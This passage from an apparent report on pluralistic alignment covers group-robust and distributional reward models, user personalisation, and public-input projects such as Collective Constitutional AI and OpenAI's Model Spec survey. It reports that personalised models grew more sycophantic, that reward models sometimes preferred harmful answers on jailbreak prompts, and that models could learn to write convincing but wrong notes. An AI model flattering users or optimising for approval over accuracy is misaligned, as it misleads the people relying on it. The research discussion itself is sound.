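With a ratio of only two to one, the reward model did no better for the minority than tossing a coin.

Their method trains a separate reward model for each group and then looks for the language model that maximises

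the lowest average reward of any group − β × drift from the starting model

At each step, the algorithm finds the group that currently gets the lowest reward and trains the model to increase that group's reward. The method does not need group labels for users. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned users, and repeats. In the experiments, every user was in the right group after four rounds.

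For the groups in the table, the resulting model beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. With ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one data, the figures were 55% and 45%. The test had only 50 prompts, so each figure is uncertain, but the minority also did better in the two other pairs of groups tested. Real users would be harder to sort, because GPT-4 followed a written description of each group's taste, while a person may want brevity at work and conversation at home. Someone also has to decide how many groups to look for, and a small group without its own reward model gets no protection.

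The rule can also give a tiny group a lot of power. Suppose each group's first choice among the bread answers gets 2 points, its second 1 and its third 0. If the chatbot must always give the same answer, B wins, because every group gets at least 1 point from it, while A and C each leave one group with 0. B would still win if the 40% who dislike A shrank to 1%. This scoring also assumes that one group's 0 is as bad as another's, which can't be checked from reward scores because they have no absolute meaning. A group that gave every answer low scores would always look worst off.

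### Keeping a record of the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a less drastic change, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, it estimates an average μ and a spread σ for each answer, and the probability that someone prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. A large spread suggests that people disagree about an answer, or judged it by different standards. This method needs no group labels.

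The researchers tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. The researchers then used a version of the new reward model that rated each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of scores, so an answer rated well only if hardly anyone would object to it. This reduced the figure to 13%. That version judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

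This works well for harmful requests, where a strong objection is usually a good reason for caution. Elsewhere it could make a chatbot bland, because many people find frank answers about religion or politics offensive and the model would learn to avoid them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend that developers read the answers with the widest spreads and find out what people disagree about. That takes longer than changing a formula but is probably more useful, because the right response depends on the cause of the disagreement.

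### Facts and safety

A company can reasonably look for a compromise when users disagree about taste, but compromise can make a model less accurate when they disagree about facts. If 30% of users reject a correct answer about vaccines, proportional training would make the model wrong nearly a third of the time, and a rule that protects the worst-off group could do even more damage. Sometimes, though, both sides of a factual dispute are right. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes a question that can be answered with either 1957 or 1963, depending on how the reader understands it. Picking the more popular date teaches a model that the other is wrong, when the best reply would give both and explain the difference.

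Safety raises a similar problem. A responsible chatbot will always disappoint people who want instructions for a weapon, so a method that looks for the least satisfied group may well select them. Kirk and colleagues ask whether some feedback should count as legitimate, since people may also want things that harm themselves, such as a chatbot that pretends to be human. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should put a fixed set of objective standards first, and accepts that this would exclude a vast range of real human preferences.

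Almost any developer will need some such limit, but setting one also means choosing whose preferences win. A ban on medical advice does little harm to someone with a family doctor and much more to someone without one. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what they have ruled out, who decided, and whether the decision silences some groups more than others.

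## Can a model adapt to one user or one group?

A chatbot that can tell users apart could give one baker a technical explanation and another a short tip, instead of giving both the style most users prefer. The simplest way to do this is to save a note about what each user wants. At the other extreme, a company could train a whole model for one person. The table lists the main options, from simplest to most complex.

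| Option | Feedback it needs | What changes | Main cost | Can the user inspect or undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions and memory | A written request, or past chats | Text added to the model's input | Extra text to process with each question | Mostly, because the notes are readable |
| Reward adjusted while the model answers | About 10 to 20 comparisons | A few weights used to rank possible answers | Generating and scoring several answers | Easy to reset, hard to read |
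| Reward model with a user profile | A few comparisons, plus many from other users | A list of numbers fed into the reward model | Training the shared reward model and a chatbot that uses it | Easy to delete, not readable |
| Adapter for a user or group | Usually more examples than a profile needs | A small set of added weights | Training and storing each adapter | Removable, not readable |
| Separate model | Typically thousands of comparisons | All the weights | Training and running a whole model | Only by going back to an earlier model |

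Storage alone makes a full personal copy of the model impractical for most people. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a million copies would need 16 petabytes. An adapter with 20 million weights takes up 40 megabytes, or 40 terabytes for a million users. Six reward weights need only 24 bytes per person.

### Instructions and memory

A custom instruction is feedback that the user writes once, such as "keep answers short". ChatGPT applies it to new conversations until the user changes or removes it. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes similar settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, which change the style of answers but not the model's capabilities.

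Memory gathers such information without the user having to write it down. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct it in their own words. But the summary leaves some things out, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that influenced it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but does not delete it. Deleting a chat may leave behind a memory saved from it, so removing a fact completely requires finding every copy.

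These notes can also affect the shared model. If "Improve the model for everyone" is on in a personal account, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as chats. A correction someone made for their own benefit can therefore become training data for the model everyone uses.

### A reward with personal weights

People often recognise an answer they like without being able to say what they like about it. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, infer this from comparisons. They assume that people differ mainly in how much they value a few qualities, and write user i's reward as

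rᵢ(answer) = λᵢ₁ × φ₁(answer) + λᵢ₂ × φ₂(answer) + …

Each φ is a base reward, which gives an answer the same score for everyone, and each λ is the weight this user puts on that base reward. These personal rewards then go into the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose there are two base rewards, one for technical detail and one for informality. The first baker's weights are 1 for technical detail and 0.2 for informality, and the second baker's are the reverse.

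| Answer | Detail | Informality | First baker's reward | Second baker's reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: technical explanation | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| B: short, chatty tip | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

The first baker's reward for A is 1.7 higher than for B, which implies an 85% chance of choosing A. The second baker's reward for A is 1.1 lower than for B, which implies a 25% chance of choosing A.

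For a new user, the base rewards are already known, so the method only has to estimate the weights. It chooses the weights that maximise the log-probability of the user's choices, minus a penalty for large weights. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights and the user chooses A over B, the best estimate is about 0.42 for detail and −0.32 for informality. The informality estimate could easily be wrong, because A was both more detailed and more formal, and one choice can't show which quality mattered. A better second question would offer two equally detailed answers, one more informal than the other. If their informality scores differ by 2 and the user picks the more informal one, the estimates become 0.61 for detail and 0.27 for informality. The user now seems to like both qualities but to care more about detail.

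Shenfeld and colleagues choose the questions automatically, picking answers for which the user's preference is still most uncertain. In their tests, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

The base rewards come from data in which many users judged the same pairs of answers. An algorithm finds a few patterns that explain the choices, and a neural network learns to score new answers on them. Nobody names these patterns in advance, but GPT-4 suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" when the researchers showed it the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for each. The chatbot can write several answers and show the one with the highest personal reward, without changing its weights.

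Most of the tests used simulated users. One test had 84 of them, each with two preferences, such as a taste for short answers. Personalised answers beat the original model's 77% of the time after five comparisons and 85% after 20. Training a separate reward model for each user took about 25 times as much data to perform as well. In a simulation based on PRISM participants, answers that followed each person's written instructions beat ordinary ones 61.9% of the time. Answers produced with factorisation did so 76.7% of the time after five comparisons.

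The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons to set their weights and another 15 to test the result. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 77%. This is a good result for so little feedback. But the test did not include answers tuned to the average volunteer, so some of the gain may have come from qualities that almost everyone liked.

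Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use a more flexible kind of profile in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. A neural network uses a few of the user's comparisons to estimate a hidden list of numbers and the uncertainty of each. The numbers need not stand for separate qualities such as detail or informality. The reward model takes this profile as an extra input.

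In one test, one simulated user always chose the more helpful answer and another always chose the more honest one. On pairs where they disagreed, a small model using variational preference learning predicted their choices with 75% accuracy, while an ordinary reward model managed 50%, no better than chance. With four simulated users, the figures were 61% and 53%. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested variational preference learning against factorisation, it did about as well after five comparisons but stopped improving after ten.

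### Adapting to a group

With an adapter, a model can learn a law firm's house style or a school's way of setting out lessons. One person seldom provides enough feedback to train an adapter from scratch, so pooling feedback from a group is often more practical. The company can use an existing group, such as a school's staff, or look for people who make similar choices. Poddar and colleagues mention the related approach of training small language models on data from particular communities.

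A group adapter has the same weakness as a shared model, on a smaller scale. If 60 of a school's 100 teachers want detailed lesson plans and 40 want outlines, an adapter trained on all their choices will tend to produce detailed plans for everyone. Splitting the group would help, but each subgroup would have less data, and the company would need to know which subgroup a new teacher belonged to.

A company can instead combine a user's profile with evidence from similar users. *P-GenRM* (2026) tests a reward model that scores an answer several times and combines the results. Sixteen scores based on the user's profile plus eight based on similar users worked better than 32 based on the user's profile alone. But adding more scores based on similar users did not always help, presumably because even people with similar tastes differ.

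People also belong to several groups. Suppose the first baker's weights are typical of a professional association and the second's of a parents' forum, and someone belongs to both. Averaging the weights gives 0.6 for each quality and a 57% chance of choosing the technical answer, which is only slightly better than even. Yet this person may always want the technical answer at work and the chatty one at home. Letting them switch between two adapters would probably work better than blending the adapters.

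### What real users preferred

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation on the people who had supplied the feedback. Two years after the original study, they invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, and they used the old ratings to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. The first learned from everyone's ratings together. The second also learned a "soft prompt" for each person, which is ten numerical tokens placed before the person's question. A soft prompt works much like a very small adapter, although training in this experiment also changed the weights that everyone shared. Each soft prompt was a personal mixture of shared components, so the model could use patterns learned from other participants.

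Participants talked to both versions, the original model, and a Llama model given a written description of them. They did not know which was which. The table's last column shows how much more or less they said they would pay for a weekly subscription.

| Version | Preferred after the first answer | Rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) | Price compared with the original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
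| Personal soft prompt | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training alone accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings, and personalising the model added only 1.5 points. This may be partly because people who ask about different things already get different answers from a shared model.

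The written descriptions did worse than no personalisation, largely because they led to shorter answers. The prompts were simple and the models fairly small, so this does not show that ChatGPT's memory is ineffective. Descriptions based only on demographic details such as age, gender and employment were rated 52 on average, compared with 59 for those that also summarised the person's past preferences. This is a reason not to use demographic groups as a substitute for feedback.

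Reward models show a similar gap between real and simulated users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models predict which of two answers a person will prefer. For simulated users with very different tastes, its personalised method was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a shared model. For real judgements from PRISM, the personalised method was right 61.8% of the time and the shared model 60.1%, while variational preference learning did slightly worse than the shared model.

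Adapting to new users is particularly difficult. In the simulated data, Shenfeld and colleagues' method was 94.4% accurate for users it had trained on but only 81.1% accurate for new ones, well below the shared model's 90.5%. Lee and colleagues' version of factorisation represents each user as a range of possible preferences, which makes it less likely to draw firm conclusions from a few choices. It was 95.1% accurate for new users, and it estimates a profile in 0.6 milliseconds once the system has processed the person's comparisons. Variational preference learning takes 0.2 milliseconds. Methods that fit each new user's weights by repeated adjustment, including Shenfeld and colleagues', take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

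Clear-cut test cases may explain part of the gap between simulated and real users. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for instance, one answer follows a user's personal criteria and the other violates them, whereas a real person may find both acceptable. Real people's choices are also hard to predict from examples. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave AI judges samples of one person's past judgements. This improved their simulation of that person by an average of only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

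Kirk and colleagues tested simulated users by having GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the four versions in the same overall order as the participants did. But it picked the individual's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reading the person's real conversations raised this to 40%. GPT-4o also had a strong bias towards whichever version came first. Simulated users can therefore help to compare methods, but they are poor evidence that a method suits a particular person.

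### Wrong, stale and private profiles

A model's profile of a user can be wrong from the start. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had language models extract facts and preferences from real WildChat conversations and from simulated ones, then asked people to check them. The models made more mistakes with the real conversations. They recorded "is learning French" from one request for a translation, and five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. In a small trial, a checking model flagged doubtful entries for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%.

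The models also used too much of each user's profile. Human judges considered about 20% of the profile entries relevant to a given question, while the models selected 40% to 60%. Even when the models had only the relevant entries, the judges found 54.6% of personalised answers no better than generic ones. AI judges rated the personalised answers more highly than people did, and some gave extra credit just for mentioning the user's interests. The human judges were not the users themselves, who might have liked some of these answers more or found them more intrusive.

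A profile can also become out of date. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for its memory system. Between 2025 and 2026, the system's score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and its score for long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. These are large improvements, but the system still makes many errors. General preferences may last longer than personal facts, such as someone's job or diet. When PRISM participants reread what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their views, though almost half made edits.

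Privacy is harder to protect when the system infers things the user never said. A series of choices between religious and secular answers could reveal someone's faith, and the result might be stored as numbers that the person can't read. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) call this risk "essentialism and profiling" in *Personalisation within bounds*. They cite research that built numerical profiles of people's values and took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence.

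Participants in the PRISM-X experiment were more comfortable with personalisation when they took an active part. They rated methods based on ratings or stated preferences at an average of 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history, demographics or psychological traits. Chat history scored fairly well for usefulness but less well for autonomy. Asking users for a few comparisons therefore has an advantage over silently reading their old chats, even if it takes more effort.

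Personalisation can also reinforce what someone already believes. If the system infers that a user dislikes opposing arguments and stops showing them, the user can't rate one well, so the profile appears to be right. Asking an occasional question outside the usual pattern would help, much as Shenfeld and colleagues' method selects uncertain comparisons, but it would not remove the incentive to flatter. Both trained versions in PRISM-X were more sycophantic than the models without this training, and participants tended to rate sycophantic answers more highly. When either the user or the model was sycophantic, the other also tended to be slightly more sycophantic in the next turn.

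### What no user may change

In their 2023 paper, Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control. The top level consists of restrictions that nobody can remove, mainly on content likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must enforce them. At the second level, that company, or one that builds a product on the model, can add its own rules, such as a ban on hate speech or a requirement to give several views on contested topics. At the third level, users can choose anything the first two levels allow. For instance, they could make a chatbot rude or sarcastic, but not have it explain how to build a bomb.

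The top restrictions can't be just another term in a weighted reward. If a harmful answer loses 2 points on safety but gains 3 from the user's personal weights, it still outranks an otherwise equal safe answer. The company has to rule out forbidden answers first and use the personal reward only to rank the rest. An adapter needs a similar safeguard, because training it on someone's choices could weaken the base model's refusals.

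Some of OpenAI's current settings follow a similar hierarchy. ChatGPT users can adjust warmth and emoji use, workspace administrators can restrict memory, and parents can manage some memory settings on linked teenagers' accounts. In rare, high-risk situations, OpenAI may use limited earlier context for safety even if the user has turned memory off. That could help the chatbot respond to someone in danger, but it also means that earlier information can still affect its responses after a user turns off personalisation.

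Most disputes are likely to arise at the middle level, because companies decide there what counts as a matter of taste. A user who asks a chatbot never to contradict them may want a gentler tone, or may want it to endorse a false belief, and a company can allow the first without the second. Similarly, a baker who finds warnings tiresome could ask for shorter ones, but the chatbot should still say that spelt contains gluten if the loaf is for a guest with coeliac disease.

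## Can the public decide what a model is trained towards?

Even with personal settings, the company still decides which rules apply to everyone. The public could help write those rules. A thumbs-down on the vague answer about dense bread records one person's reaction to one reply, whereas a rule such as "Choose the response that is most easily understandable" also applies to questions nobody has asked yet. People can also support a rule for someone else's sake, as when a sighted person wants a chatbot to work well for blind users.

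Constitutional AI is a direct way to train on written rules, because a model judges answers by a list of principles called a constitution. The developer normally writes the list, but the training works the same way whoever writes it.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public to write a constitution for a model. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

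Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything a constitution could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

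Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The organisers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with one statement, while 86% of each group agree with another. The first has slightly more support overall (88% against 86%), but it scores 0.69 (0.98 × 0.70) and the second scores 0.74 (0.86 × 0.86). The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would enter the constitution. Since neither share can exceed 1, a statement needed the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group.

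The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They chose this cut-off only because a list of similar length was less likely to disrupt the training. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

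*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers the objection, because a smaller group can block a rule that most people like. But it protects only the groups that Polis finds. If a rule harmed 5% of the people in each group and they all voted against it, the rule could still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily.

### What the public's model did differently

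The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness. The public's principles therefore affected only the harmlessness training. Paid raters compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the raters' choices into chess-style Elo ratings.

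| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The public's principles did not measurably reduce the model's ability or helpfulness. Huang and colleagues label the last score inconsistently, but in their discussion they treat the 22-point gap as a slight advantage for Anthropic's constitution. With a gap of that size, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution would win about 53% of comparisons, and the difference is barely significant.

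The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

Some answers also differed in ways that matched the principles. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer, while the public model explained the evidence that it was real. On political questions, the public model more often declined to give an opinion, so its answers matched the views of every American political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model's did. This is consistent with the participants' request for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their opinions.

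These results suggest that the constitution influenced the model, but they don't show how faithfully the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows each of its principles. The public also had no say in how to resolve conflicts between principles. The researchers gave every principle equal standing and left the trade-offs to the model.

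The public model was a research experiment, and Huang and colleagues do not report releasing it. The project did have a small effect on a deployed model, Claude 3. Anthropic said in that model's March 2024 model card that it had added a principle from this research about respect for disability rights. Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a longer document that its own staff drafted. Joe Carlsmith, an employee who helped write it, discussed the work in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026).

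### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. OODA Loop reported in early 2024 that the company was forming a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of its changes to the spec.

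OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the larger effort, in which people judged answers instead of voting on rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated three of the answers to represent different opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

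OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure probably overstates how well the Spec matches participants' views. The Spec's rules are often vague, and OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preferences, which likely affected how it interpreted the rules. Where a rule was vague, the model may have favored the kind of answer people usually like.

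The next step was to turn these disagreements into proposed rules. In one approach, a model suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In another, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. In one conversation, the researcher's approach picked up participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach missed. But the researcher's approach takes far more work and would be hard to repeat with a million participants.

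OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept, including a change to the rule on political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), which reproduces the wording, the old rule allowed "general" persuasive content. The new rule allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician or party, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people.

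OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that were popular with participants. Many wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected the political proposal because it could be used to target individuals on a large scale, and deferred the erotica proposal until it had done more research and product work. OpenAI's rules on political campaigning still prohibit individualised campaign messages, even when a person reviews them before they go out.

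The accepted change mostly clarified an existing rule, while the other two would have altered what the model may do. OpenAI had said that proposals to change higher-ranking rules were less likely to succeed. The company also had a reasonable case on political targeting, because participants judged one answer at a time and had no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign requested a million. Still, OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

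This input changed OpenAI's rules, but its effect on ChatGPT is harder to establish. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, and that its deployed models do not yet fully follow it. The new wording probably influenced later training, but OpenAI's account of the survey includes no test of a model before and after the change.

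### From rankings to reasons

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers returned to the same survey to find out why people had preferred some answers to others. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built rubrics from criteria that participants had rated from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). Each prompt came with six ready-made criteria, and participants could add their own. After cleaning the data, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

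The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion with a positive average rating was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and here it kept neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

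In the full version, each criterion that an answer satisfies adds

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

to the answer's score. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as one that only its author rated, if the average ratings are equal. This gives a single person's idea much more influence than a simple count would. The researchers then divide the total by the highest score an answer could get.

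To test the rubrics, the researchers asked 982 people, including 685 from the original survey, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. In a little over 60% of individual comparisons, people preferred the answer that the rubrics scored higher. That answer also placed higher in the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, which suggests that the rubrics capture shared preferences better than individual ones.

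GPT-5 models typically met about two of the four criteria in the shorter rubrics. A developer could train a model on these scores, as with other rubrics, but Hitzig and colleagues present them as a way to diagnose a model's behaviour. They report no such training, so CoVal has not been shown to have changed a deployed model. They also caution that an answer with a perfect score would probably reproduce some of the crowd's quirks.

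### Notes that both sides find helpful

A different approach rewards a model for writing things that opponents can agree on. It comes from Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out the core of the algorithm, which predicts each rating as

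overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates the last four quantities from the ratings alone, so nobody has to state their politics. The slant term accounts for support that comes from only one side, and the helpfulness term, which captures the remaining support, is the note's score.

Suppose the overall average is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Everyone on the first side rates note A 1, and everyone on the second side rates it 0. The formula fits these ratings if the note's helpfulness is 0.2 and its slant is 0.5. Both sides give note B an average of 0.8, so its helpfulness is 0.5 and its slant is 0. If 90% of the raters belong to the first side, A has the higher simple average, 0.9 to 0.8. The algorithm ranks the notes by helpfulness, so B comes out ahead, 0.5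 to 0.2, however many people are on each side.

Li and colleagues propose letting language models write notes too, while people still do all the rating. They also propose training the models on those ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of rater would judge a new note. The system would combine these predictions into an expected helpfulness score and use that as the reward. A note that pleased only the larger side would earn little reward, unlike under reward models that average everyone's preferences.

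Training models on Community Notes ratings is still mainly a proposal. Li and colleagues report no training run, though they cite 2024 research in which an automated system could sometimes write notes about as good as people's. X began a pilot with AI note writers in July 2025, but accepting a model's notes does not require training it on the ratings. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) built a system under the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but its feedback came from citations of scientific papers. A paper can collect many citations from one school of thought while its rivals ignore it, so this does not test rewarding agreement between opponents. None of this work shows that Community Notes ratings have changed a deployed model.

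A model trained on such a reward could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong, and raters on both sides might believe them. It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. Li and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty as well, and having one AI argue against a note while another defends it, so that raters can see its weak points. They also worry that AI could write more notes than raters can keep up with, and that human writers could lose interest.

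The method seems best suited to claims that both sides can check. If someone asks a chatbot whether to end a pregnancy, an answer acceptable to both sides of the abortion debate might be too vague to help.

### Feedback that belongs to everyone

In all these projects, a company or research team decided what to ask. Volunteers can also pool their feedback and let anyone train on it. *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2024), by Shachar Don-Yehiya and many co-authors, argues for such a pool because leading AI companies collect most feedback and keep it private. It draws ideas for sustaining the pool from open-source software and citizen science. Users would give feedback to models specialised for, say, their language or profession. They would benefit as those models improved, and their feedback would also go into the general pool.

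A full system in which users keep giving feedback because their own models keep improving remains a proposal, but some of its parts exist. Don-Yehiya and two colleagues released ShareLM, a browser plugin that lets people rate their chats and donate them to a public collection, after deleting any they want to keep private. Researchers have also made good use of other open collections, including WildChat and the French government's chatbot comparisons. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes crowdsourcing and citizen science as ways to make the collection of training data more democratic.

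OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from 2023, came closer to controlling the whole process. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and gave them about 461,000 quality ratings. The project trained chatbots on this data, and Hugging Face used one of them to launch its public chatbot, HuggingChat, that April. Volunteers' choices therefore shaped the training of a deployed model, though not one as popular as ChatGPT. The project stopped collecting data later that year.

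The volunteers were not representative, even though anyone could join. Among contributors who answered a survey, 89% were men and the median age was 26. Researchers can recruit a more balanced group, as they did for PRISM and Community Alignment, but then they choose the participants and the questions. Companies also don't have to use open feedback data, however good it is.

### Who gets the final say

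The main argument for public input is legitimacy. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a few executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability, and argues that any better system must be representative, transparent and accountable. People may also accept a rule they dislike if they consider the process fair. *What are human values* (2024) provides some evidence for this. It asked 500 Americans to consider divisive questions, such as what advice to give about abortion, and judge which values were wisest. About 89% thought the result was fair, even if their own value had not come top. However, the participants did not have to use a chatbot that followed the result, which would be a harder test.

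A fair process also has to include the right people. Anthropic's participants were all American, and OpenAI's all had to be able to read English. Neither company limited its survey to its own users. Including non-users makes sense for rules that also affect them, such as those on political persuasion, but less sense for rules on how long an answer should be.

Even a well-chosen sample can produce too few votes per statement to measure agreement precisely. If the votes in Anthropic's project were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement got about 139, of which about 49 came from the smaller group. With 85% agreement, the margin of error in that group would be about 10 percentage points. Whether statements near the cut-off were included probably depended partly on chance.

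The studies also differ on how much common ground people have. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation, with a gap of 75 percentage points between agreement and disagreement on the median statement. But *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses the PRISM data, calls the idea of a single aligned model "an illusion of consensus". Both findings could be right, because people who agree that a chatbot should be unbiased may disagree about which answer is biased. Asking about particular answers, as OpenAI did, reveals disagreement that asking about principles would hide, but someone at the company then has to work out what rule people had in mind.

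Lack of expertise is a more serious objection for some rules than for others. Most people can judge whether a chatbot should be polite, but few can judge how much chemistry it can safely explain. Participants can sometimes recognise expertise on moral questions. In *What are human values*, the values of women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled the women as experts. The study did not test technical questions.

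Cost is a weaker objection. Huang and colleagues paid the raters who compared their models at least $15.50 an hour. At that rate, an hour from each of 1,000 people would cost $15,500, which is trivial for a large AI company. Most of the expense is in moderating statements, drafting rules and checking whether the trained model follows them. Deliberation, in which people hear evidence and discuss it before voting, would cost more, but Huang and colleagues think it might produce more considered principles.

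The company's control over the process is the hardest problem. Anthropic and its partner chose the first statements, removed some that the public submitted, and set the cut-off. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the rankings and decided which proposals to accept. Each step required judgement, and both companies published much of their data so that others could check it. But participants had no way to appeal, and neither company had promised to follow the result.

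Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her subject is how fast AI should develop, but a similar assembly could choose the questions about a chatbot's rules. It would still need some power over the company, such as a law or a contract, to make the answers count. Without that power, a company could still announce in advance how much support a proposal needs and which safety limits it will not change, and promise to explain every refusal. Participants would then at least know before voting what their votes could change.

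## Can a few users corrupt a model for everyone?

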